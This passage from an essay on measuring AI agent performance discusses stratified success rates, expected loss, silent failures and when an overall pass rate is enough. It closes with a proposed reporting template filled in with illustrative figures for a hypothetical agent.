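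The best protection is to choose the strata before seeing the results, keep them from one report to the next and publish the number of tasks in each. Outsiders can then combine the strata in other ways. This won't stop a developer from training its agent on the tested strata, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores can create a false sense of security. Independent audits of real work would help.

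A single number is easier to follow than several, and managers and journalists will look for one anyway. METR uses this argument to defend its single estimate of human cost in the NanoGPT test, even though the horizons depend heavily on that estimate. A headline number is reasonable if it measures what the reader needs. A company worried about costly mistakes could track expected loss, and one planning its staffing could track how much human time the work still takes. To see whether the agent itself has improved, a company should keep the task mix and the costs fixed from year to year, just as using a fixed mileage made California's Company X and Company Y comparable. Severe failures should still be reported separately, because an average can improve even as such failures become more common.

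### When the plain share is enough

METR suggests that an overall pass rate may be enough to compare agents if every task is equally valuable, or if tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. It is wary of making strong claims about either condition. If each agent solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, the agent with the higher share solves everything the other does and more, so it scores higher under any weights. Agents A and B don't meet the second condition, since A is better at approvals and B is better at hard tasks.

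More conditions have to hold before the share can be used to estimate saved labour. The failures have to be obvious and quick to fix, as with the Postal Service's unreadable envelopes, and they have to arrive steadily enough for staff to keep up. The units also have to reflect working time. Some support requests and data entry probably meet these conditions. A company can check with a fairly small audit, and if the conditions hold, it can rely on the share alone.

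### A reporting template

The template below is a new proposal, but most of its entries use published measures. The right-hand column contains Agent B's entries, with invented details where the example has none. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by treating one month's results as a sample.

| What to report | Agent B |
|---|---|
| Work covered, and who chose it | All 1,010 tasks that arrived in the month; staff kept none for themselves |
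| Autonomy share, with its unit | 90.7% of tasks; 85% of human working time |
| Success by stratum | Routine: 828 of 900 (90–94%); hard: 80 of 100 (71–87%); approvals: 8 of 10 (44–97%) |
| Worst stratum | Hard tasks and approvals, both at 80% |
| Expected loss | $121,440, of which $100,000 comes from approvals; lower than Agent A's if a failed approval costs less than $24,460 |
| Human time left | 140 hours, compared with 350 by hand |
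| Silent failures | Auditor redid all approvals and 100 other tasks logged as complete; 3 of the 100 were wrong |
| Peak demand for help | 9 tasks at once, after a software update; 3 staff on duty |
| Changes since the last report | New model version; same strata and costs |

A developer that lacks the data for a row should mark it unknown instead of deleting it. If the row for silent failures is marked unknown, for example, a buyer knows to run an audit before relying on any of the success rates.
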